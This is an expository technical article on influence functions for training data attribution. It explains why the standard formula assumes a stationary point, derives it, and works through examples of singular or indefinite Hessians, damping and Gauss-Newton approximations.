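# Influence functions: why they assume a stationary point, and why influence through lower layers is hard to compute

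## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for a given model output. Developers use it to find mislabelled data, debug a model that behaves strangely and decide what to train on. Influence functions are among its best-known tools. They come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can shift an estimate, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. A recurring difficulty is that the standard formula assumes training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and the training of large networks almost never reaches one.

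### An antelope taken for a deer

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) give an example of attribution in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned an image classifier on animal photographs until it labelled more than 90 percent of the test images correctly. It misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, labelling 12 of them as deer. Yeh and colleagues then scored the training images by how much each one raised or lowered the network's "antelope" score on those 12 test images. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the score most. Each of the four shows an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and is labelled as the other animal.

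Their explanation is that training on such pictures taught the network to keep the antelope score low whenever a small antelope appears beside something large. This is plausible, and it suggests a remedy (clean the labels, or allow several labels per image). But it rests on scores from one method and a look at the pictures. The claim that the four images caused the mistake means that the network would not have made it if it had been trained without those images or with different labels on them.

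### Parameters, gradients and layers

A network computes its outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. The loss l_z(θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z. For a classifier, it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n training examples small, sometimes with an added penalty on large weights. This average plus any penalty is the training objective L(θ). The query q is the input whose prediction we want to explain, here the antelope.

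The gradient ∇l_z(θ) gives the rate at which the loss on example z changes with each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, takes small steps in the opposite direction. A stationary point is a parameter setting where the gradient of the training objective is zero, so gradient descent stops there. The gradients for individual examples need not be zero at that point, but they cancel out. If an example with a nonzero gradient is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the parameters have to change to reach a new stationary point. Influence functions are meant to calculate that change.

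A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. Telling these apart requires second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It has one row and one column for every parameter, so a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters has a Hessian with 57.6 billion entries.

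Convexity removes most of these complications. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every stationary point of a convex objective is a global minimum, and a strictly convex objective has at most one. Logistic regression has a convex objective, unlike a network with several layers.

The last layer is the final linear layer, which multiplies a vector of features by a matrix of weights to produce one score per class. The lower layers are all the layers before it, and they turn pixels into features. If we freeze the lower layers and train only the last layer with the usual classification loss, the problem is convex, and an optimiser can get very close to a stationary point. If we train the lower layers as well, the problem is no longer convex.

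### Leave-one-out retraining

Koh and Liang put the question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change without this training point? The direct way to answer is leave-one-out retraining. One trains the network, removes z, trains again, and compares the loss on the query:

l_q(θ₋z) − l_q(θ)

where θ₋z are the parameters from the second run. A positive value means that the loss on q went up when z went away, so z had been helping.

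Scoring n examples by retraining without each one takes n + 1 training runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. A dataset of a million images would therefore need a million and one runs. That count is enough only if training is deterministic, which it usually isn't. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that random starting values and random batches can make two runs on the same data end in different models. The difference between a run with z and a run without it therefore combines the effect of z with random variation, and the effect of one example among a million is probably much smaller than that variation. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as many runs.

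Leave-one-out retraining is still the usual standard. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) say that influence functions aim to estimate its result, though they note that it is sensitive to randomness and tends to miss effects that come from a group of examples. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the methods in *Bergson*, their software library for attribution, as approximations to the effect of leaving out a single example. They also assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the individual effects.

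If the effects of individual examples are assumed to add up, one can test influence scores by retraining without many examples at once and comparing the result with the summed scores. Quirke and colleagues did this with 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model, on a fine-tuning task. A widely used form of influence function reached a rank correlation of 0.26 with the retraining results. Unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final parameters through every step of training, reached 0.98. Retraining outcomes were therefore predictable in this setting, so noise cannot explain the low correlation. The comparison does not show which shortcut in the influence calculation caused it, and the assumption that training has finished is only one of the candidates.

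A method can be criticized on two separate grounds. It may approximate leave-one-out retraining badly, or leave-one-out retraining may be the wrong thing to approximate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats separating the target from the approximation as a major methodological lesson of recent work, and much of the argument over influence functions is hard to follow without this distinction.

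### Three ways to avoid retraining

Recent papers, such as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), still compare three older methods, all of which score training examples without retraining the network from scratch.

Influence functions replace the removal of an example with a very small change in its weight. They measure how fast the trained parameters would change if z counted slightly less in the training objective, and how that change would affect the loss on q. The formula combines three terms. The gradient of z measures how strongly z pushes the parameters, the inverse of the Hessian determines how far they move in response given all the other examples, and the gradient of q converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. Scaling the result to the full weight of one example in n estimates the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang derived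 the formula for parameters that minimise a strictly convex objective.

The representer point method, which produced the antelope scores, works on the last layer alone. Yeh and colleagues keep the features that the lower layers compute and refit the last-layer weights Θ₁ with a penalty λ‖Θ₁‖² added to the objective. At a stationary point of this penalised objective, each class score for a query is exactly a sum over the training examples. Each term is the similarity between the training example's features and the query's, multiplied by a weight that depends on how sensitive the example's loss still is to its own class scores. Training images with large negative terms lower the score. The method decomposes the refitted model's score but does not predict how that score would change if the model were trained without an example, so Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count it among the estimators of leave-one-out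 influence.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes gradient tracing, or TracIn, which follows the loss on the query q through training and credits each rise or fall to the examples used in that step. In practice, it uses products of gradients at a handful of saved checkpoints. It needs no Hessian and no stationary point. Unlike leave-one-out, it keeps the training set fixed and explains how the loss on q got from its starting value to its final value.

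### The critique of 2020

Pruthi and colleagues object to the two earlier methods in a short discussion (Section 4.4) and in an appendix. They raise some of these objections against only one of the methods, but later writers often conflate the objections.

Influence functions approximate retraining by assuming that the parameters are at a minimum, with a zero gradient and suitable curvature. Pruthi and colleagues object that one can seldom rely on these optimality conditions, because deep networks are "rarely, if ever, trained to even moderate-precision convergence". They write that the representer point method also depends on optimality conditions, so the same objection applies to it.

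The appendix raises three more objections, which apply only to representer points. The penalised refit requires a "complex, memory-intensive line search", a procedure that chooses the length of each optimisation step by testing how far the objective falls along the step's direction. The refit also produces a different model from the original, so the influences may not be faithful to the model being explained. Finally, it is unclear how to study influence that passes through the parameters of the lower layers, because a stationary point is harder to compute there.

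Pruthi and colleagues also object that the Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters, so inverting it takes a lot of computation. Representer points, as far as they can see, explain a prediction score but not a loss. Their last objection is to leave-one-out retraining, and it applies to influence functions because they approximate that retraining. When the training set contains copies or near copies, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even though together they matter. The antelope case may be an example, since the four photographs share the same fault and have much the same effect. If any one were removed, the other three would probably still keep the score down.

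| Objection in Pruthi and colleagues | Influence functions | Representer points |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on optimality conditions that deep networks rarely meet | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a memory-intensive line search or a second-order solver | No | Yes |
| Explains a model different from the original | No | Yes |
| Leaves influence through the lower layers unclear | No | Yes |
| Must invert a very large Hessian | Yes | No |
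| Undervalues examples that have near copies | Yes | No |
| Explains a score but not a loss | No | Yes |

A "no" in the table means only that the paper does not raise the objection against that method, which may still have the problem. For example, in their main image experiment, Pruthi and colleagues found that the Hessian of the whole network took too much computation, so they computed influence functions on the last layer only. They restricted gradient tracing to the last layer as well. Neither method's definition requires this restriction, whereas the representer decomposition applies only to a linear layer. The table's row on lower layers therefore records a difference in principle that did not appear in that experiment.

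The critique also comes from researchers who were proposing a competing method, and they argue most of these points in a sentence or two without testing each one separately. Their experiments mainly rank the three methods by how quickly each finds mislabelled images, and a method can rank low for many reasons besides the lack of a stationary point. Earlier researchers had also anticipated part of this critique. Koh and Liang had tried their formula on a network that had not converged, and Yeh and colleagues had warned that a retrained model may behave differently and had offered a refit that imitates the original network's outputs. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, have since found that gradient tracing adds up the training steps as though a change at one step did not affect the later ones.

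None of this makes the objections wrong, and the first four rows of the table are more closely related than the paper suggests. Both methods need a stationary point, but of different objectives. Influence functions need one for the objective the network was trained on, in all the parameters under study, and a user who receives a half-converged network has no way to reach one without heavy computation. Representer points need one only for the penalised last-layer problem, which is convex, so a user can reach one with a line search. Doing so changes the model, and freezing the lower layers keeps the problem easy enough to solve.

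## How the influence formula is derived, and where the zero gradient is used

The stationary-point requirement is older than deep learning. Statisticians first used influence functions to study estimators such as means, medians and regression coefficients, and they often define an estimator as the solution of an equation. For example, the coefficients of a least-squares regression are the values at which the gradient of the squared error is zero. The zero gradient was part of the definition of such estimators, and it was easy to reach for small models.

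### From robust statistics to machine learning

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* defines this derivative as the rate at which the estimate changes with t, at t = 0, when a small share t of the data distribution's weight is shifted onto a single value x. For the mean, this rate is x minus the mean. It grows without limit as x moves away from the mean, so a small fraction of extreme observations can move the mean by any amount. For the median, the rate depends only on which side of the median x falls, not on how far away it is.

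The chapter also covers estimators that solve an equation of the form "the average of ψ is zero". Differentiating that equation gives the influence of x as minus the inverse of a matrix of derivatives, times ψ at x. If ψ is the gradient of the loss, this is the formula that machine learning now uses. The chapter considers only distributions for which the equation has a unique solution.

People who fitted regressions had the more practical worry that one of their data points might be an outlier. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that leave-one-out retraining took too much computation even then, so statisticians looked for shortcuts. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to a least-squares fit. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) describes attempts to base such diagnostics on the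 influence curve, by varying the weight of a single case. But Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve, which relies on a functional of the true distribution, "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose.

Koh and Liang took the formula from Cook and Weisberg as a classic result and applied it to the loss on a single query. Their main addition was to use it at a larger scale. Most earlier experiments had used small datasets, in one case 24 observations and 10 parameters, whereas Koh and Liang worked with tens of thousands of images without ever writing out the Hessian.

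### The derivation

Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, which minimise the training objective L(θ). Now give one example z some extra weight ε:

L(θ) + ε·l_z(θ)

Let θ(ε) be the minimiser of this new objective, so that θ(0) = θ̂. Since z already has weight 1/n in the average, setting ε = −1/n cancels it. This leaves the loss on the other n − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum, so θ(−1/n) is the leave-one-out result θ₋z. (Koh and Liang fold any penalty into the individual losses, so this also holds for penalised objectives, and H then includes the penalty's second derivatives.) Retraining would find θ(−1/n) directly, whereas the influence formula approximates it by extrapolating along the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0.

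The gradient at a minimum is zero. For every ε close to zero we therefore have

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε·∇l_z(θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 this equation reads ∇L(θ̂) = 0, so the derivation relies on a stationary point from its first line.

The equation defines θ(ε) only implicitly, and it is not obvious that the solution changes smoothly with ε. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that it does by using the implicit function theorem, which places three conditions on the equation's left-hand side. It must have continuous derivatives, it must equal zero at the starting point (θ̂, 0), and its matrix of derivatives with respect to θ must be invertible there. Under these conditions, exactly one smooth curve θ(ε) passes through θ̂ and solves the equation for small ε. The left-hand side is a gradient, so its derivatives are second derivatives of the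 loss. The loss must therefore be twice continuously differentiable, and the matrix that must be invertible is the Hessian H.

We can now differentiate the equation with respect to ε:

[∇²L(θ(ε)) + ε·∇²l_z(θ(ε))] · dθ/dε + ∇l_z(θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets disappears and the first is H, which leaves H · dθ/dε + ∇l_z(θ̂) = 0. Solving for the slope gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇l_z(θ̂)

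Extrapolating to ε = −1/n gives the estimate of the retrained parameters:

θ₋z ≈ θ̂ + (1/n)·H⁻¹∇l_z(θ̂)

Finally, the chain rule converts a movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the query q:

l_q(θ₋z) − l_q(θ̂) ≈ (1/n)·∇l_q(θ̂) · H⁻¹∇l_z(θ̂)

As with actual retraining, a positive value means that z was helping. The sign convention differs between papers. For example, Bae and colleagues' slope has no minus sign because they reduce the weight on z, whereas Koh and Liang increase it.

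### What each assumption buys

Koh and Liang derive the same result by a slightly different route, which makes the role of the zero gradient easier to see. They expand the zero-gradient equation around θ̂ and solve it before simplifying anything:

θ(ε) − θ̂ ≈ −[H + ε·∇²l_z]⁻¹ [∇L(θ̂) + ε·∇l_z]

The term ∇L(θ̂) is not multiplied by ε. If it is nonzero, the right-hand side does not shrink to zero with ε, and dividing by ε gives no finite rate of change. Koh and Liang set ∇L(θ̂) = 0 only at this step, which removes the term. Because the final formula does not contain ∇L, a program can evaluate it at any parameters where H is invertible, and you can't tell from the output whether training had reached a stationary point.

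The zero gradient also explains why the definitions in robust statistics and machine learning agree. The older definition, from robust statistics, adds weight to a point x by taking that weight from all the other data, whereas Koh and Liang add weight to a point z and leave the other weights unchanged. Scaling down an objective does not move its stationary point, so at a stationary point the two changes have the same effect to first order.

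The implicit function theorem needs only a stationary point with an invertible Hessian. It also applies at a saddle, where the formula describes how the saddle moves. For the formula to describe the effect of retraining, the stationary point has to be a minimum, and the only one. If L has a single minimum for each small ε, a fresh training run that converges must end on the curve θ(ε), wherever it started. If there are several minima, a fresh run may end in a different one, and the slope at θ̂ gives no information about that.

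Convexity secures most of this at once, but the kind of convexity matters. Koh and Liang assume that L is strictly convex and treat this as equivalent to a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, but strict convexity is a weaker condition. The function θ⁴ is strictly convex, yet its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Bae and colleagues assume strong convexity, which means that the curvature in every direction stays above some positive constant. That rules out cases like θ⁴. They add that even if every individual loss is strongly convex, the perturbed objective is guaranteed to be strongly convex only until z has lost its whole weight of 1/n. Beyond that point z would have a negative weight and could make the objective curve downwards.

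The need for two derivatives is easier to get around. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The influence formula therefore does not reflect how close an example lies to the corner, and it considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when they calculated influence. Across the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a much smoother curve. Violating this assumption can therefore be fairly harmless, at least for a linear model.

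The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is the hardest part of the formula to compute, but leaving it out changes the results. When Koh and Liang left it out for logistic regression on the same two digits, every training image with the query's label looked helpful and every image with the other label looked harmful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. With H⁻¹ included, many images with the query's label turned out to be harmful. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. If removing z pushes the parameters in a direction in which the other examples vary little, the resistance is weak and the parameters move a long way.

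### A worked example with three targets

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which it predicts for every input, and the training targets are 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a target y is ½(θ − y)², so its gradient is θ − y. The average gradient is θ − 3, which is zero at the minimum, θ = 3. The individual gradients there are 2, 1 and −3. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1.

The target 6 has gradient −3, so the slope dθ/dε is 3. Removing this target corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ moves by −1, from 3 to 2. The true answer is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but is only two-thirds as large as the true change.

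The objective here is smooth and strongly convex, the gradient is exactly zero and H is invertible. The only assumption that fails is that ε is small, so the whole gap is the error of a first-order approximation. In this case we can write down the exact curve,

θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε)

which has slope 3 at ε = 0 but becomes steeper as ε falls towards −1/3. It becomes steeper because removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. After the 6 has gone, only two-thirds of H remains to resist the movement, but the formula still divides by all of H.

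With n targets and mean θ̂, removing a target y moves the mean by (θ̂ − y)/(n − 1), while the formula gives (θ̂ − y)/n. To see how quickly the difference shrinks as n grows, we can repeat the targets 1, 2 and 6 many times, which keeps the mean at 3, and remove a single 6.

| Number of targets n | True θ after removal | Formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.8966 | 2.9 | 0.0034 |
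| 300 | 2.98997 | 2.99 | 0.00003 |

When n grows tenfold, the gap shrinks roughly a hundredfold, while the effect of the removal shrinks only about tenfold. The gap as a share of the true effect is therefore 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

The last line of the derivation also introduces an error, because the query loss is curved too. Suppose a query has target 4. Its loss at θ = 3 is 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 raises the loss by 1. The loss actually rises by 2.625, partly because θ moves further than predicted and partly because the loss grows faster than linearly. With 300 targets, the predicted rise is 0.01 and the true rise is 0.01008. In both cases the formula correctly predicts that removing the 6 raises the loss, but at n = 3 the predicted rise is less than half the true one.

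### When there are many parameters

The formula can be inaccurate even when n is large if the model also has many parameters. In least-squares regression with p coefficients, removing an example moves the parameters by exactly the formula's prediction divided by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at that example depends on its own target. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. In the three-target example, p = 1 and every leverage is 1/3, so dividing the predicted movement of −1 by 2/3 gives the correct −1.5.

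So the formula underestimates the effect of removing an example, especially for examples with high leverage, which tend to be unusual. This can also change how the examples rank, unless they all have the same leverage, in which case every score is too small by the same factor.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a modified formula for models with many parameters and compares the usual one with a Newton step. A Newton step approximates an objective by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. When we take this step from θ̂ on the objective without z, we divide by the curvature of the remaining examples rather than by all of H. In the three-target example, the step lands exactly on 1.5 because the objective is quadratic. For other convex losses, the only error comes from changes in the Hessian between the old minimum and the new one. The statistician Daryl Pregibon observed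 in 1981 that the step is remarkably accurate for leaving one example out of a logistic regression. For models such as logistic regression, an algebraic identity also makes it quick to compute the n matrix inversions, one for each example.

According to *Rescaled Influence Functions*, the Newton step should be very accurate when the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) similarly summarises existing theorems, which show that one Newton step ends close to the true minimum if the loss is sufficiently strongly convex over the whole domain and its Hessian is sufficiently Lipschitz. The argument bounds the gradient that remains after the step, then uses strong convexity to convert this into a bound on the distance from the minimum. A network with several layers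 does not meet the convexity condition, so these theorems do not cover it.

### Evidence from convex models

Koh and Liang ran the best-known test of the formula under its own assumptions, using logistic regression. They trained the model to recognise the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with 55,000 training images, 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty of 0.01. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients and can get very close to the minimum of a convex objective. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified and calculated the influence of every training image on the loss on that image. For each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, they retrained the model without it and compared the actual change in loss with the prediction.

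Koh and Liang write that the two "matched closely" and show this in a scatter plot, but they give no correlation coefficient for this experiment; the 0.95 above is for the support vector machine. The plot covers one test image, though they report that the same trend held more broadly. Because they chose the 500 images by predicted influence, the test shows whether large predictions are accurate, but not whether the formula misses other influential images.

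Bae and colleagues partly fill that gap by choosing their examples at random. They fitted logistic regressions to two small medical datasets, one on cancer and one on diabetes, again with L-BFGS and an L2 penalty of 0.01. They deleted 20 training examples from each dataset, one at a time, and measured how far the retrained model's outputs differed from those that influence functions predicted. The differences were very small, and they conclude that the formula accurately captures the effect of retraining in this setting. Twenty deletions is a small sample, and a random example usually has little effect, so this test is weaker than Koh and Liang's for examples with large effects. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the formula works for penalised logistic regression.

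Koh and Liang also tried the formula on a problem they had created deliberately. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, with about 20,000 patients and 127 features. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 other features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three readmitted children pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

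## When the Hessian cannot be inverted

The logistic regressions whose influence estimates closely matched retraining had an L2 penalty. This penalty adds the same positive curvature in every direction, so their Hessians had inverses. The Hessian of a network with several layers usually has no usable inverse, and this can be true even at an exact stationary point.

Schioppa and colleagues proved that the influence formula describes a well-defined curve wherever the Hessian is invertible, whether or not the gradient is zero. Along that curve, the gradient of the reweighted objective keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, every point on the curve is a stationary point, so the formula describes how the stationary point moves as the objective is reweighted. If the Hessian cannot be inverted, the formula does not define a curve, even when the gradient is zero.

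### A network with two parameters

Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it on one example with input 1 and target 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero wherever ab = 1, and at a = b = 0.

An eigenvector v of the Hessian H is a direction that H only scales, so that Hv = μv. The eigenvalue μ is the curvature of the objective in that direction. The inverse has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/μ, so it does not exist if any eigenvalue of H is zero.

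At a = b = 1 the network fits its example perfectly, so the point is a minimum. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are 2 and 0, and the zero makes it singular. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which hardly changes their product. At a = b = 0 the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the Hessian is invertible but indefinite (it has eigenvalues of both signs). This point is a saddle, and raising a and b together from it lowers the loss.

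### Where flat and downward directions come from

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, attribute singular and indefinite Hessians to training that stops before it reaches the optimum. The example above shows that finishing the training would not be enough. A standard decomposition explains why. For an example i, let u be the network's outputs, J the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and C the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

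H = G + R

G = average over examples of JᵀCJ

R = average over examples of Σₖ gₖ∇²uₖ

The first part, G, is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. It contains the curvature of the loss function, while R contains the curvature of the network.

When a network is large relative to its training set, G must have flat directions, because each example contributes at most one nonzero eigenvalue per output. For example, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an image classifier with 1,972,792 parameters, ten outputs and 47,500 training images. Its G has at most 475,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least three-quarters of its eigenvalues are zero. Many networks also contain exact redundancies. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.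 *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats a network's Hessian as singular by default.

The Hessian's negative eigenvalues can come only from R. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so neither C nor G has negative eigenvalues. R can have them because g and the second derivatives it multiplies can each be positive or negative. R vanishes if g is zero for every example, meaning that the network fits each one perfectly, but a stationary point does not guarantee this.

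*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a ReLU network, R contains only second derivatives that pair a parameter in one layer with a parameter in another. Each layer on its own therefore has no negative curvature. The loss curves downward only when parameters in more than one layer change together, as at the saddle of the two-parameter network.

### What small and negative eigenvalues do to a score

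The influence score is a sum with one term for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Each term is the product of the components of ∇l_q and ∇l_z along that eigenvector, divided by its eigenvalue. Suppose there are three eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 2, 0.001 and −0.5, and both gradients have a component of 1 along each. Leaving out the common factor 1/n, the score is 0.5 + 1000 − 2 = 998.5.

Nearly all of this score comes from the flattest direction. If the true eigenvalue there were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the score would fall by half, although the objective would look almost the same. Such a term can be real, since the parameters do move a long way in directions that the other examples barely constrain. When Koh and Liang altered training images imperceptibly to flip a classifier's predictions, they found that the alterations moved the images in directions of low variance. But a first-order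 estimate is least reliable when the parameters move far.

Singh and colleagues found the same sensitivity in theory. They used the influence formula to derive a lower bound on a network's loss on new data, with the Hessian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue in the denominator. The bound grows without limit near the size at which a network can only just fit its training set.

A negative eigenvalue causes a different error. Removing z would make gradient descent move the parameters along ∇l_z, because z would no longer push them the other way. The formula predicts movement the same way along directions of positive curvature, but along directions of negative curvature it divides by a negative number and predicts movement the opposite way. The formula computes where the stationary point moves, and that point is a maximum along directions of negative curvature, so gradient descent moves away from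 it.

### Damping

The usual remedy is to replace H by H + δI, where I is the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by δ. In the three-direction example this gives:

| Damping δ | Term for 2 | Term for 0.001 | Term for −0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1000 | −2.00 | 998.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 90.9 | −2.04 | 89.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.40 | 2.04 | −100 | −97.6 |
| 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 100 | 102.4 |
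| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

A little damping reduces the effect of the flat direction but slightly amplifies that of the negative one, because it moves the eigenvalue −0.5 closer to zero. The negative direction dominates the score when δ is close to 0.5, reversing the score's sign just below that value and contributing with the opposite sign just above it. The score stabilizes only when δ is well above 0.5. Small amounts of damping are therefore safe only if there are no negative eigenvalues.

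Damping is equivalent to adding the term (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the objective, which pulls the parameters towards their trained values θ̂. This term has zero gradient at θ̂, so a stationary point stays stationary. The damped formula estimates how far the parameters would move if z were removed while the added term held them near θ̂. The term has little effect in directions with curvature far above δ. In directions with curvature far below δ, it provides nearly all the resistance to movement, and the curvature from the other training examples has almost no effect. If δ is very large, every direction is of this kind, and the ranking of training examples becomes that of the plain dot product ∇l_q · ∇l_z. Damping therefore changes the quantity being estimated, and the user has to choose δ.

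Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian of a small convolutional network because it had negative eigenvalues. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. However, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the trained parameters, so the test partly relies on the parameters staying close to θ̂, as damping does.

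Larger networks can need a much larger δ. Schioppa and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with L2 regularisation of strength 10⁻⁴. The lowest eigenvalue of its Hessian was about −5, so δ would have to exceed 5, or 50,000 times the regularisation used in training, to make every eigenvalue positive. A δ that large would outweigh the curvature in every direction where the curvature is well below 5. They also found that conjugate gradient, a standard method for applying an inverse Hessian, produced scores with no predictive power, because it assumes that all eigenvalues are positive.

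### Three different L2 terms

Weight decay and damping are easy to confuse when comparing −5 with 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻⁴ is weight decay, a penalty used to train the ResNet, whereas the 5 is a requirement on damping, which is not used in training. The representer point method adds a third L2 term.

| | Weight decay | Damping | Representer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | (c/2)‖θ‖² | (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² | λ‖Θ₁‖² |
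| Pulls towards | Zero | The trained parameters | Zero |
| Acts on | Usually all weights | All parameters under study | Last-layer weights |
| Enters | During training | When calculating influence | In the refit after training |
| Effect on the model | Shapes the original model | None | Produces a refitted model |

Papers often write λ for all three and call each of them L2 regularisation. Koh and Liang used 0.01 both as a training penalty for logistic regression and as damping for the convolutional network. They describe damping as L2 regularisation on θ, which is accurate only for the second derivatives, because a penalty centred on zero would have a nonzero gradient at θ̂ and would move the stationary point. Kreer and colleagues describe damping more exactly, as a regulariser centred on the trained parameters.

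Weight decay helps make the Hessian invertible, because its second derivative is part of the Hessian of the training objective and raises every eigenvalue by c. But c is usually tiny. Schioppa and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model. Making c large enough for the Hessian to be safely invertible would mean training a different network. Damping avoids this because it changes only the estimate, not the model. The representer penalty is there to make the decomposition into training examples possible, which then requires no Hessian inversion.

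### Dropping the network's own curvature

The second remedy is to discard R and use the Gauss–Newton Hessian G, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near θ̂. This removes every negative eigenvalue but leaves the zero eigenvalues, so practitioners also add damping. G + δI is then invertible for any positive δ. Zhu and Cangelosi present this as the standard substitute for H in deep learning.

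The error from using G in place of the Hessian depends on how much of the curvature is in R. At the saddle of the two-parameter network, G is zero, although the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and −1. At the minimum, R is zero, so G equals the Hessian. Hong and colleagues expect R to be small in very wide networks too, where the outputs stay close to linear in the parameters throughout training.

An experiment on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, tested how approximating the Hessian affects the accuracy of influence scores. The images and networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For each setting, the network was retrained 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the training set, about 5,000 runs in all. The retraining results were then compared, by rank correlation, with influence scores from five versions of the Hessian, ranging from the exact one to the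 crudest approximation in common use. The exact Hessian generally did best, with Gauss–Newton close behind or level.

How much Gauss–Newton lost depended on the length of training. In a network with eight layers, the total drop in correlation from the exact Hessian to the crudest version divides as follows:

| Training | Share of the drop due to replacing H by G |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 72% |
| 100 epochs | 19% |
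| 1,000 epochs | 5% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. These figures fit the theory, since g shrinks as the network fits its examples better. They also mean that Gauss–Newton is least accurate for partly trained networks, where people are most likely to use it because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

The experiment used no damping, because a given δ would have affected the five matrices differently. Hong and colleagues instead ignored every eigenvalue between −10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ and inverted the rest, including any large negative ones. The exact Hessian still did best, which suggests that the curvature in R has some predictive value. However, they did not try other cut-offs, and the networks were tiny.

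For larger networks, the evidence supports using the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian as long as it is inverted accurately. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a rough inverse of this matrix with a more accurate one. With the accurate inverse, the rank correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining was around 0.5 in many settings. In a convolutional network it reached 0.6, against 0.25 for the rough inverse, though the 0.6 comes from averaging scores over several trained models. So part of the poor record of influence functions in deep learning is due to inaccurate inversion, which more computation would fix.

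### Keeping only the leading directions

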